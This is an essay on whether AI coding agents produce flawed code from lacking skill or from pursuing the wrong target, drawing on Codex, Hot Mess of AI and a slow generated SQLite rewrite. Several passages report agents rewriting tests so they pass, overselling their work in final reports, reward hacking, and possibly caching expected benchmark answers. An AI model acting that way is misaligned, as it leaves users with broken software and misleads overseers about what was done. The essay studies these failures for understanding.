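# Do AI coding agents lack the skill to write correct code, or do they aim at the wrong goal?

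## The two explanations for bad generated code

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Programmers now give these agents a good deal of their work, and many complain that the code runs, and often passes its tests, but is bloated, badly arranged or not what they wanted. One common explanation, the *inability view*, is that the model lacks programming skill or doesn't understand programs. Another, the *wrong-target view*, is that the model has the skill, but its behaviour works towards something other than what the user wants, such as passing a test or making the job look finished.

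A small invented case shows the problem. The secretary of a tennis club asks an agent to clean up the ballot mailing list so that no address appears twice. The agent writes this:

```python
def clean_list(members):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for m in members:
        if m["address"] not in seen:
            seen.add(m["address"])
            result.append(m)
    return result
```

It also writes a test that enters the same row for Ada Moss of 4 Mill Lane twice and checks that it comes out once. The test passes, but on the real list Ada shares that address with her husband, who is also a member. The function drops him and one member of every other couple in the club, so each couple loses a vote.

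### Three senses of "correct"

Whether that function is correct depends on which of three things "correct" means. It can mean that the code compiles (where the language requires that) and runs without crashing. It can mean that the code meets the specification, the written statement of what the software must do. Or it can mean that the code fulfills the user's *intent*, which is what the user needed, including whatever the request left unsaid. The club's function is correct in the first two senses, because it runs and no address appears twice. It is not correct in the third, because the secretary wanted one envelope per household, with a ballot for each person who lives there. The test checks only part of the second sense, because it tries only one input.

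*Sloppy code* may run correctly but is needlessly long, duplicated, inconsistent or hard to change. A version of the function that takes two hundred lines, repeats the address comparison in four places under four different names, and merges each household into one row listing all its members would be sloppy but correct in all three senses. A neat one-liner that removes a row only when it matches another row in every column would run, but it would be correct only in the first sense. Ada's two entries on the real list have different phone numbers, so both would stay and she would get two ballots.

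Sloppy code still causes problems, mostly later. Florian Herrengt, in a passage that the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, describes a team on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. The person who worked on the feature can't say where its data comes from and has to ask the agent, and the project has become too convoluted for anyone on the team to follow. Herrengt offers this only as a sketch, but it explains why people worry about sloppy code even when it works today.

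### How a coding agent works

Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives a one-sentence definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His *How coding agents work* explains the loop. The language model only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, called the *harness*, sends the model a set of standing instructions (the *system prompt*), a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model's answer may contain a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the test suite. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which keeps no memory between calls. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool request, usually a report to the user on what it did. The model generates this report just as it generates its other text, and the AI safety researcher Ryan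 Greenblatt has described agents that oversell their work in such reports.

An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again many times. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents brute force tools for finding solutions, and says the user first has to reduce the problem to a clear goal. Much of the dispute is about that goal. The secretary gave the agent a goal in one sentence, and the agent narrowed it further when it wrote the test.

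Two stages in training the models behind these agents bear on the dispute. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing and code, so it picks up programmers' usual habits, both good and bad. In a later stage, called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a programming task many times, and an automatic check, such as a test suite, scores each attempt. In the simplest version, the reward R is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to raise the average R. All three versions of the club's function would pass the Ada test and earn R = 1, so this reward doesn't distinguish a version that loses votes from one that doesn't, or two hundred lines of code from eight. Companies also use other signals, some of which may well reward clean code.

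### The case for inability

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post on the security company's blog, rejects the comparison of language models to compilers, the programs that translate a language such as C into machine instructions. Enthusiasts use the comparison to argue that programmers will soon stop reading code, just as they stopped reading machine instructions decades ago. A compiler has to preserve meaning, so if it changes what a program does, the compiler has a bug. A language model gives no such guarantee. The same request can yield different code on different runs, and a request like "fix the authentication bug" leaves open which system, which bug and what would count as fixed.

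The difficulty remains even when the input is exact. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three gave the obvious translation, but none pointed out that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large for its type, while Python produces a bigger number. The author concedes that no exact translation is possible without knowing what the original programmer expected to happen in that case. The example is therefore weak evidence that the models lack skill, since a human translator would face the same problem, though a careful one might have mentioned it.

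The post's other example is harder to classify. Its author had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code, and it crashed for one user. The user asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it, and submitted the change with a long and confident explanation. The change stopped the crash, but the tool then returned nothing and failed its tests. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's file system treated as identical. The author writes that Claude had either missed the fact that the recursion could never go deep or not been convinced by it. This could be a failure to understand the program or an attempt only to make the error message disappear, and the post doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

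A model can be skilled without offering guarantees. Human programmers give no guarantees either, and the post itself recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer on their first day with a code base.

Conrad Irwin argues that language models lack a skill that good engineers have in "Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software", written in August 2025 for Zed, which makes a code editor. He says good engineers build a mental model of the requirements, write code, build a second mental model of what the code actually does, and then fix the differences. He grants that language models write code well, and revise it reasonably well once somebody has identified the problem, but says they can't keep the two mental models accurate enough to compare. They assume that their code works, guess whether to change the code or the test when a test fails, and sometimes delete everything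 and start again. He thinks this happens because language models are bad at noticing what is missing from their context, give too much weight to the most recent text, and make up details. Nielsen's *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything* adds that people revise and simplify their mental model of a problem, while the usual remedy for a language model is to give it more text.

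Irwin reports no measurements, and he was writing before November 2025. *An AI state of the union*, in Lenny's Newsletter, summarizes Willison's view that agents went from "mostly works" to "actually works" that month. One of the symptoms Irwin describes also fits the other explanation fairly well, because an agent that aims only for a passing test can get there equally well by editing the code or the test. Still, similar complaints have continued with newer models. David Abram, whom Willison (2026) quoted in March, says that language models "don't understand the system" and don't know why a decision is right or wrong. A later post from Zed, written when more of the team was using agents daily, describes agents pushing on through unclear situations and abandoning tasks half-finished.

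### The case for a wrong target

Ozy Brennan argues in Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that much of what looks like stupidity comes from training that rewarded the wrong thing. Brennan's example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may aim well but have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian went bareheaded, and the child was wearing one. On Brennan's account, Claude Code is like the drone that aims well when it rewrites a test suite so that the suite passes. It can leave the tests alone, but in training "it learned to make the tests pass", which isn't necessarily the same as writing what the user wants. Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand and claims nothing about an inner life. *Target* is used the same way here, to mean the condition that an agent's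 behaviour in fact works towards, whatever anyone asked for.

Brennan's essay gives a plausible mechanism for how Claude Code came to behave this way, but no experiment to support it. Brennan also concedes that an agent sincerely trying to help may fail to grasp things any person would, such as that an app for teaching children to read shouldn't come with written instructions. One commenter objected that if every departure from what we want counts as misalignment, so does every ordinary bug.

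That objection seems right but incomplete. The wrong-target view explains bad code only if the model could have written better code. Krystian Wojcicki gives a small example in *Coding is not solved* (2026), though he isn't arguing for this view. He had a model write a caching layer, which stores answers so that a program needn't fetch them twice. The model didn't handle a second request for the same item arriving while the first was still under way "until explicitly prompted", so it could write the missing code. Defenders of the inability view can reply that the skill lay in noticing that the code was needed, which Wojcicki had done himself.

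In *AI can code, but it can't build software* (Byte Sauna, 2025), Matias Heikkilä describes people who write to him with an app they generated and ask him to make it ready for real customers. When he looks at the code, he usually finds that this means throwing it away. His sample is skewed, because people whose generated app worked had no reason to write to him. He says models solve isolated, well-defined problems at a good rate but fail at production software, which does hundreds of easy things at once and has to stay maintainable throughout. He adds that he doesn't really know why. Both explanations fit this pattern. Hundreds of interacting parts may be more than a model can keep track of, or its training may have consisted largely of isolated problems with a test at the end.

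### Is coding solved?

Others claim that there is little bad code left to explain. The best known is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, so he knows the product unusually well but also has an interest in selling it. In a February 2026 podcast interview, transcribed on Versolexis, he said coding is largely solved "at least for the kind of programming that I do", and he expected the rest to follow over the coming months. That is narrower than the summary on the interview's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, which lists why he believes coding is "solved" among its topics. He had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still looked at the code and wanted a human to review anything beyond a throwaway prototype.

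Cherny narrowed the claim again when the journalist Casey Newton put the engineers' objections to him for Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He called the critique "totally right" and said that he works on small, fairly new code bases. For customers with very large and complicated ones, such as NASA, he said coding is "not solved yet". By June he was describing a shifting bottleneck. *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that once agents at Anthropic removed the delay in writing code, the constraint became review, and then maintainability and security. Sloppy code is therefore still an issue even where writing code is supposedly solved, and Anthropic has agents working on that problem too.

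The developer Waldek Mastykarz responds to the slogan without naming Cherny. He agrees that models are getting close to turning a clear specification into working software. But he divides software engineering into four layers: the business objective, the product design, the technical design and the implementation. Models have become very good at implementation. In an established company, though, a developer asked to add a button first has to find out which service owns the feature, what security rules apply and why nobody built it before, and few of the answers are in the code. In the terms used above, Mastykarz grants correctness in the second sense but doubts it in the third. Cherny's view, once he has qualified it, is similar.

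### What hangs on the answer

If agents lack the skill to write correct code, rewording requests will help only so much, and it makes sense to give agents small tasks, review every line and wait for more capable models. Trail of Bits would add tools that can prove a change preserves a program's meaning. If agents aim at the wrong goal, waiting may not help, because a more capable model is better at reaching whatever goal it has. Brennan's drone would keep shooting at hats even if its aim improved. The remedy in that case is to change what training rewards and, in the meantime, to improve instructions and checks. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026) in August, thinks that with a verification system and proper direction, AI can already produce highly complex software and refine it until it works.

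Boris Cherny says his team deleted more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5, in an interview given the day after the model's release and published in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026). Many of the deleted lines had corrected mistakes that the new model no longer made. He advises users to delete their own accumulated instructions every six months and to restore one only when the model repeatedly fails at the same point. The deletions can't show whether Opus 5 had become more skilful or had acquired a better target, because a new model brings new training along with any new capability.

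## How to tell a lack of skill from a wrong goal

A useful comparison keeps the same AI model and changes only how fully the user states what the software should do. The move to Opus 5 doesn't offer this comparison because it changed the AI model. A simple mathematical model with two numbers shows why keeping the AI model the same is useful.

### Aim and skill as two numbers

Suppose an agent does a job properly only if it aims at what the user wants and then hits what it aims at. Let *a* be the chance that it aims at what the user wants, and *h* the chance that it hits whatever it aims at. Then

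success = *a* × *h*

Two hypothetical agents each do 100 jobs. The misaimed agent has *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.9, so it works towards the right thing in 50 jobs and finishes 45 of them properly. The clumsy agent has *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.5, so it works towards the right thing in 90 jobs and also finishes 45 of them properly. A user who counts only good results sees no difference between the two agents.

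The difference appears when the user states the target so fully that *a* rises to 1. The misaimed agent then finishes 90 jobs and the clumsy agent only 50. Perfect skill would have the opposite effect:

| Agent | *a* | *h* | Success now | Target fully stated (*a* = 1) | Perfect skill (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaimed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

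The comparison also lets us calculate both *h* and *a*. The success rate with the target fully stated is *h*, and dividing the old success rate by *h* gives *a*. For the misaimed agent, *a* is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

Among other simplifications, this formula ignores accidental success. In a tennis club without couples, the function that removes repeated addresses would have done what the secretary wanted, even though the agent aimed only to avoid repeating an address. If *g* is the chance that a misaimed attempt still does the job, the formula becomes *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *g*. With *g* = 0.4, the misaimed agent succeeds in 65 jobs out of 100 rather than 45, and the division above overestimates *a* as 0.72 instead of 0.5.

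A longer specification can also supply knowledge that the agent lacked, so a fair test has to describe the result and leave the method to the agent. The secretary describes the result when she writes "every member must get one ballot". If she writes "compare the name and the address together", she has done part of the programming, and the agent's success is then weak evidence of its skill.

Finally, a longer specification is harder to follow. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that completed Python code, not today's agent of the same name. Some requests chained simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by roughly a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten. In another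 request, Codex was given four numbers and had to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It left out one subtraction and multiplied only two of the numbers. These requests specified everything, so the failures look like a lack of skill. Current agents can handle far longer requests, but writing everything down may still raise *a* and lower *h* at the same time.

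### OpenAI's definition from 2021

The same paper tried to define the difference between the two kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues call a model *misaligned* if it can do what the user wants but "chooses" not to, and merely incompetent if it can't. They admit that it is unclear in what sense such a model has intentions, so they give conditions that an experimenter can check. Suppose the model produces output B where the user would prefer output A. The model is misaligned if

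- it is capable of producing A, and
- it is capable of telling the situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

A model can be capable of a behaviour that it doesn't show when asked. It counts as capable here if careful prompting, a small amount of extra training or a direct change to its internals can bring the behaviour out, as long as the method draws on an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one. Bringing out a behaviour in this way is called elicitation, and it can show that the model had the skill all along. A model also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

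The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, so that it runs but gives a wrong answer. One function, for example, should list the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the planet nearer the sun comes first. The researchers then gave Codex each of the 158 problems in several ways: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, or with no examples. Some prompts also contained an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

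Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The instruction helped a little but didn't remove the gap, which grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which re-examines the result, notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, but gained more from clean ones. It classes the effect as unwanted imitation. Bugs tend to follow bugs in the code that Codex learned from, so a model trained to predict the next piece of text is predicting well when it continues buggy code with more buggy code.

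This is a very clear case of a wrong goal, because the same model solved the same problems better when only the surrounding code changed. But the evidence is stronger for one condition than for the other. The results with clean prompts show directly that Codex could write better code. The researchers only assumed that it could tell when the user wanted better code. They expected that a little extra training would teach the model to recognise the instruction, but did not report trying this. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unusual that they left the model unable to write good code at that moment. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such mistakes. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

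This particular result is out of date. Codex had no tools and could not run its code, and OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, whereas reinforcement learning has since shaped the models behind coding agents. The definition is still useful, and so is the finding that the instruction failed. In the *a* × *h* model, stating the target raises *a* to 1, but for Codex it plainly didn't, because a comment asking for correct code was just more text to continue. So if an agent succeeds when rerun with a better specification and no hint about the method, it had the skill. Another failure doesn't show which problem it has, because the agent may lack the skill, or it may have read the instruction and kept working towards something else.

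### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

One can also run a model on the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being, in their phrase, a hot mess. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

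Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

The coding experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues that an agent has to resolve, with unit tests to check the result. It recorded each attempt as a row of digits, with a one for each test passed and a zero for each test failed, and measured the row's distance from a row of all ones.

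Suppose an agent writes the mailing list function 30 times, and two tests grade each version. Every version fails the first test, which checks that both members of a couple get a ballot, so the average error is 1, and all of it is bias. Half of the versions pass the second test, which checks that a blank address doesn't crash the program, so the average error is 0.5. The average result is 0.5 away from a pass, which squared gives 0.25 of bias, and the remaining 0.25 is variance. Over both tests, the error is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or one sixth.

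The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from models current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, they used multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at the median number of actions. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although both groups had about the same average score.

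Increasing model size did not reliably reduce incoherence. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models increased in size. They take this to suggest that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

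If this carries over to today's agents, it counts against the idea that an agent on a long job steadily works towards one wrong target. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents. But their measurements are limited evidence in the dispute over code, because they measure bias relative to a target defined beforehand, which on SWE-bench is passing the unit tests. If the Ada Moss test were the only test for the mailing list, a function that disenfranchised every couple would pass 30 times out of 30, and its measured error would be zero.

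Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The view that coding agents aim at the wrong goal is mostly about the second gap. The researchers believe this gap played no meaningful part in their tasks. But they worry that it would become the main source of error wherever developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability shrinks the other parts of the error but not this one. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, even though their main finding is incoherence.

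A repeated error doesn't show that the goal was wrong, either. If the maintainers of a library rename a function after a model's training data ends, the model will write the old name in all 30 attempts. That error is pure bias, but the model was working towards what the user wanted and only lacked the new name. The paper describes failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment. For a multiple-choice question, it measures bias as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, which a false belief produces just as well as a wrong goal does.

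Variance, too, can come from either an unstable goal or unreliable skill. An agent that repairs the code in half of its attempts and rewrites the test in the other half has an unstable goal. In other cases, a test passes in some attempts because the model can evidently write code that passes it, but not reliably, and trying again may be enough. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. A user can't average programs, but he can run several copies of an agent and keep the best result if he can recognise it.

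Scatter is easy to detect by comparing programs generated from the same request. If the request has one right behaviour and two programs behave differently, at least one of them has a bug. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, by Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, proposes using this incoherence to estimate how likely a generated program is to be wrong when there is no correct version to compare it with. When every program makes the same mistake, this check finds nothing, and the user can find the mistake only by knowing what the software should have done.

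### A database that passes its tests

SQLite is a small database engine, written in C, that other programs build in to store their data. In March 2026 the KatanaQuant blog examined a rewrite of SQLite in the programming language Rust, generated by a language model. The rewrite has 576,000 lines and passes its tests. In a test of 100 lookups by key in a table of 100 rows, SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815.43 milliseconds, about 20,171 times as long.

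The author traced part of this to the query planner, the component that decides how to find the rows matching a query. SQLite keeps each table in a tree sorted by a numeric key. To find row 42, it starts at the top and at each step discards the branches that can't contain 42. If a table declares an integer column as its *primary key*, the column that uniquely identifies each row, SQLite uses that column as the tree's key.

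In the rewrite, the lookup goes like this:

1. When someone creates the table, the program notices the primary key and sets a flag on the column to record it.
2. A query arrives that asks for the row whose key is 42.
3. The planner has to choose between searching the tree and reading the whole table from the first row to the last.
4. It never consults the flag, so it doesn't recognise the column as the key of the tree, and it reads the whole table.
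5. The program returns row 42, which is the right answer.

A test that compares only the answers can't detect this.

The missing check is a fault, but it explains only a small part of the slowness. Finding one row among 100 takes about seven steps in a tree, so 100 lookups take about 700. Reading all 100 rows for each lookup takes 10,000 comparisons, about 14 times as many. Dividing the 20,171-fold slowdown by 14 leaves a factor of roughly 1,400 that must come from elsewhere. If the comparisons took all the time, each would take about 0.18 milliseconds, long enough for a modern processor to do hundreds of thousands of simple operations. Most of the delay must therefore come from other work that the rewrite does far more slowly than SQLite for each query or row. The planner would matter more with larger tables. In a table of a million rows, a tree lookup takes about 20 steps and a full scan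 takes a million, which is 50,000 times as many before counting any other overhead.

The KatanaQuant post also describes a generated program of 82,000 lines for clearing disk space, a job that a one-line scheduled task could do. The code is sloppy, but it's hard to say that its author, human or not, couldn't program. Whether the goal was wrong depends on the request. If an agent kept adding features because the user kept asking for them, it did what the user wanted, even if the requests were unwise.

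### What each view makes of the rewrite

According to the inability view, the model failed to keep track of a large program. It wrote code that sets a flag and code that should read it, but didn't connect the two. Irwin similarly complains that language models can't maintain an accurate picture of what their code does. The overheads behind the remaining factor of 1,400 strengthen this view because they suggest the problem goes well beyond one missing line.

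On the wrong-target view, the model built what the tests measured. They compared answers, and a full scan gives the same answers as a tree search. Nothing in the process would have pushed the code towards speed, so it ended up slow. The flag supports this view, since the model had worked out that the column was special.

Somebody probably did ask for speed, which weakens this reading. Judging by the names of its components, the rewrite seems to be the project described in FrankenSQLite's *Plan to Port SQLite to Rust*. The plan, which a later specification replaced, calls for measuring performance from the first phase so that the team would never put it off. Its sixth phase also requires the program to take at most three times as long as SQLite on TPC-B, a standard test made of many small banking transactions, and to match SQLite's explanations of how it will carry out common queries. Comparing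 those explanations would have exposed the fault in the planner, because SQLite's would have shown a search where the rewrite's showed a scan.

So the intent was written down, but the checks that enforced it came late or measured something else. From the fourth phase on, the plan requires only that benchmarks show no regression. A program that is 20,000 times too slow meets that condition as long as it doesn't get slower. But the comparisons of the program's answers with those of the original SQLite begin in the first phase.

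According to a README for FrankenSQLite from early March 2026, the project had not reached its sixth phase, and the program people could run still used the simpler in-memory engine from the fourth. The components for storing tables in trees existed and had extensive tests, but the main program did not yet use them by default. If the KatanaQuant author timed that version, he or she was measuring an unfinished program. That would make the missing connection a slightly less serious fault, although 576,000 lines is a lot of code to write before connecting the main parts. That order of work would also fit a goal of producing tested components one after another, rather than a working database.

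There is some evidence, though weak, that a language model could have written a planner that uses its keys. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how Claude, Codex and Gemini built a smaller engine of the same kind, also in Rust. It has about 19,000 lines, and its listed features include indexes, which are sorted structures for finding rows quickly, and a planner that takes statistics about the data into account. Chen and colleagues' definition counts success at a related task as evidence of capability. The evidence is weak here because the author expects this engine to fail SQLite's official tests, and one reader found that joining an empty value to the text "hello" gives "NULLhello", where SQLite returns an empty value. A model may also be able to write a working planner in a program of 19,000 lines but not in one of 576,000.

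### The rerun that would decide it

To separate the explanations, an experimenter could return to the code as it was just before the timing, keep the same model and tools, and add the requirement that a lookup by primary key take at most twice as long as in SQLite for tables of 100, 10,000 and a million rows. The agent would get a program to measure this. The instructions would not mention the planner or the flag, because that would tell the agent the cause of the problem. The experimenter would run the test perhaps 30 times, as Hägele and colleagues did, since a single success or failure could be luck.

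If most runs find the unused flag, connect it and remove the other overheads, the model had the skill but the earlier process didn't use it. If the agent repeatedly measures the delay, never finds its source and keeps missing the limit, that would be strong evidence for the inability view, though the Codex experiment shows why it wouldn't be quite conclusive. Perhaps the most likely result is that the agent repairs the planner but its program is still several hundred times too slow. Both explanations would then be right, each about a different part of the program.

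The experiment's final measurement should use hidden tables and keys, because an agent that aims only to do well on the timing program might store the answers to the lookups it expects. A second group of runs should get the same extra time and a general request to look for problems, without any mention of speed. If those runs repair the planner as often as the runs with the timing program, the first attempt failed because the agent checked too little, not because the speed requirement was unstated. A third group could be given the diagnosis, such as "the planner ignores the primary-key flag". An agent that succeeds only in this group can write the repair but can't work out what its own program does, an ability that researchers also test directly. A simpler test would be to ask the agent whether the database is finished, since agents sometimes admit incomplete work when asked.

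### Is grasping intent a skill?

An obvious objection to all this is that knowing unstated requirements, such as that databases should be fast or that married people each get a vote, is part of an engineer's job. If a human engineer delivered a database that read the whole table for every lookup, and explained that nobody had mentioned speed, her employer would call her a bad engineer, not a skilled one who had aimed at the wrong goal. On this view, *a* is part of *h*, and the two camps are only arguing about what to call it.

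The objection has some force, because whether a failure shows a wrong goal or a lack of skill depends on how broadly one describes the job. The mailing-list agent has the skill to write "a function that removes repeated addresses" but lacks some of the skill needed to "help the club run its ballot".

But *a* itself contains two things that can come apart. The agent has to recognise what the user wants, and its behaviour then has to follow what it has recognised. Call these chances *r* and *k*, so that

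success = *r* × *k* × *h*

The misaimed agent's *a* of 0.5 could come from *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, meaning that it misreads half of the requests but faithfully carries out what it understood. It could also come from *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, meaning that it understands every request but works towards something else in half of them. Stating the target fully raises *r* but doesn't change *k*. An agent that misread its requests would therefore rise from 0.45 to 0.9, while one that understood them but didn't follow them would stay at 0.45, as would a clumsy agent with *h* = 0.45 and perfect aim.

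One can check *r* separately by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether a user would expect fast lookups by primary key, or whether both members of a couple should get a ballot. This is the second condition in Chen and colleagues' definition, and they assumed it without testing it. If the model answers correctly and still writes the scan, it has the knowledge, though it may have failed to recall it while writing. If it answers wrongly, the objection is right about that case, and "it can't tell what people want" and "it aims at the wrong thing" describe the same fault.

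So the dispute is partly about terminology where *r* is low, and about facts where *k* or *h* is low. Those facts affect the remedy. A model that can't infer what users want needs more knowledge of them or a fuller request, while one that knows what they want but doesn't act on it needs different training.

Training a model toward the wrong goal can also cause a real lack of skill over time. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who found AI good at implementation, where he could check the result, but "somewhere between unhelpful and harmful" for design when he didn't yet know what he wanted. Even when he understood a problem deeply, AI struggled if the task had no checkable answer. If reinforcement learning rewards only what an automatic check can score, a model gets little practice at design and may never become good at it. In that case, a clearer request from the user wouldn't help, because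 the model would lack the skill to carry it out.

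## Do models understand what their programs do?

A programmer who reads the planner in the SQLite rewrite can tell, without running it, that a lookup by key will scan the whole table. If the language model that wrote the planner can't tell this, it didn't understand the planner in the ordinary sense, and a clearer request might not have helped much. People who complain that models don't understand programs sometimes mean, more broadly, that a model has no idea what a program is for or why somebody arranged it that way. Some critics argue that language models can't have understanding because of how they learn, no matter how well they score on tests.

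### Learning Java from its text

The best-known argument of this sort comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression, such as characters on a page, and something outside language. For a Java program, that is the function from inputs to outputs that the program computes. They then imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, for as long as its developers like, but without a compiler or any examples of inputs paired with outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and say that this is their point, because the training data contains nothing about how to execute code, and more code of the same kind wouldn't supply it.

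The Python expression `7 // 2` divides 7 by 2 and rounds down, so its value is 3. A model could learn exactly where programmers write `//`, and which names tend to appear next to it, without learning that the value is 3 rather than 4.

They make the same argument about English with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It becomes very good at predicting how one islander will answer the other. But when one of them describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can't build it, because it never learned what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. This version is more relevant to intent than to execution, since the agent that wrote the tennis club's mailing list had only ever read about households.

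Real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, so it isn't pure form in this sense. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, but say the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them.

### What assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much a learner could learn from such tests. It considers assertions, lines such as `assert x == 3` that stop a program if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so a model trained on many of them gets indirect information about values. The paper's hypothetical learner gets much more information. It can choose any two expressions and any surrounding program, and it is always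 told correctly whether the two expressions have the same value there.

This is enough if every expression in the language has the same value wherever it appears. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one with the same value. For both `2+6` and `4+4`, it stops at `8`. It represents the expression by that string's position in the list, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

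Most programming languages don't work like this, because a name such as `x` can stand for different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages, modelled on Python, in which the learner fails for this reason. Each language has a secret number M, which may be infinite, and a function that returns True if a number n in the program is smaller than M. Suppose the learner asks whether the function returns True when n is 10, 1,000 and a million, and the answer is always yes. M may then be infinite, or it may be 1,000,001, in which case the function returns False for every n above a million. Getting a yes for a larger number doesn't settle the question, because M could still be finite and larger than that number.

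The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be right for every n. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A human who saw only assertions would have the same problem. Anyone who relies on a test suite also has it to some extent, because any finite set of passed tests also fits some program that fails on the next input.

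Both arguments concern models that learn only from text, but in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, coding agents also learn from the results of running their code. Meta went further by training its Code World Model partly on records of the Python interpreter executing code (*CWM*, 2025). Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from data that ties form to something outside it. Their argument therefore doesn't show that today's agents lack understanding, and only experiments can show how much they have. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), said that scepticism about future models might be premature, though they thought it far from obvious that such models would ever understand language.

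### Naur's theory of a program

Running a program shows what it does, but gives little information about why it is built as it is. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text is secondary. He calls this knowledge a *theory* in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that a person who has it can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

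His main example is a compiler. Group A had written it for one programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full program text and a lot of written design discussion, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler, though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The patches would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

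Naur says that a programmer who has the theory can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and why it is written the way it is. She can also respond constructively to a requested change, because she sees how it resembles what the program already does. In the tennis club example, she would know that each row stands for a member and each envelope for a household. If the club took the vote away from juniors, she would see that a junior's household still needs an envelope if anyone else there can vote.

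An experimenter could test a model for these abilities by putting an agent in group B's position. The agent would get a large program, its documentation and a request for an extension, and the original developers would judge whether its change uses the existing structure or ignores it. The experimenter could also ask the agent to explain and justify parts of the program, but its answers should count for less, since language models produce fluent explanations of nearly anything.

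Naur might not have accepted success on this test as proof that a model has a theory of its program. He argues that nobody can put a theory into rules, because it depends on seeing similarities, like those between faces or tunes, for which nobody can state the criteria. This is a good argument against replacing programmers with a rulebook, but it is weaker against neural networks, which learn to recognise faces without anyone stating the criteria.

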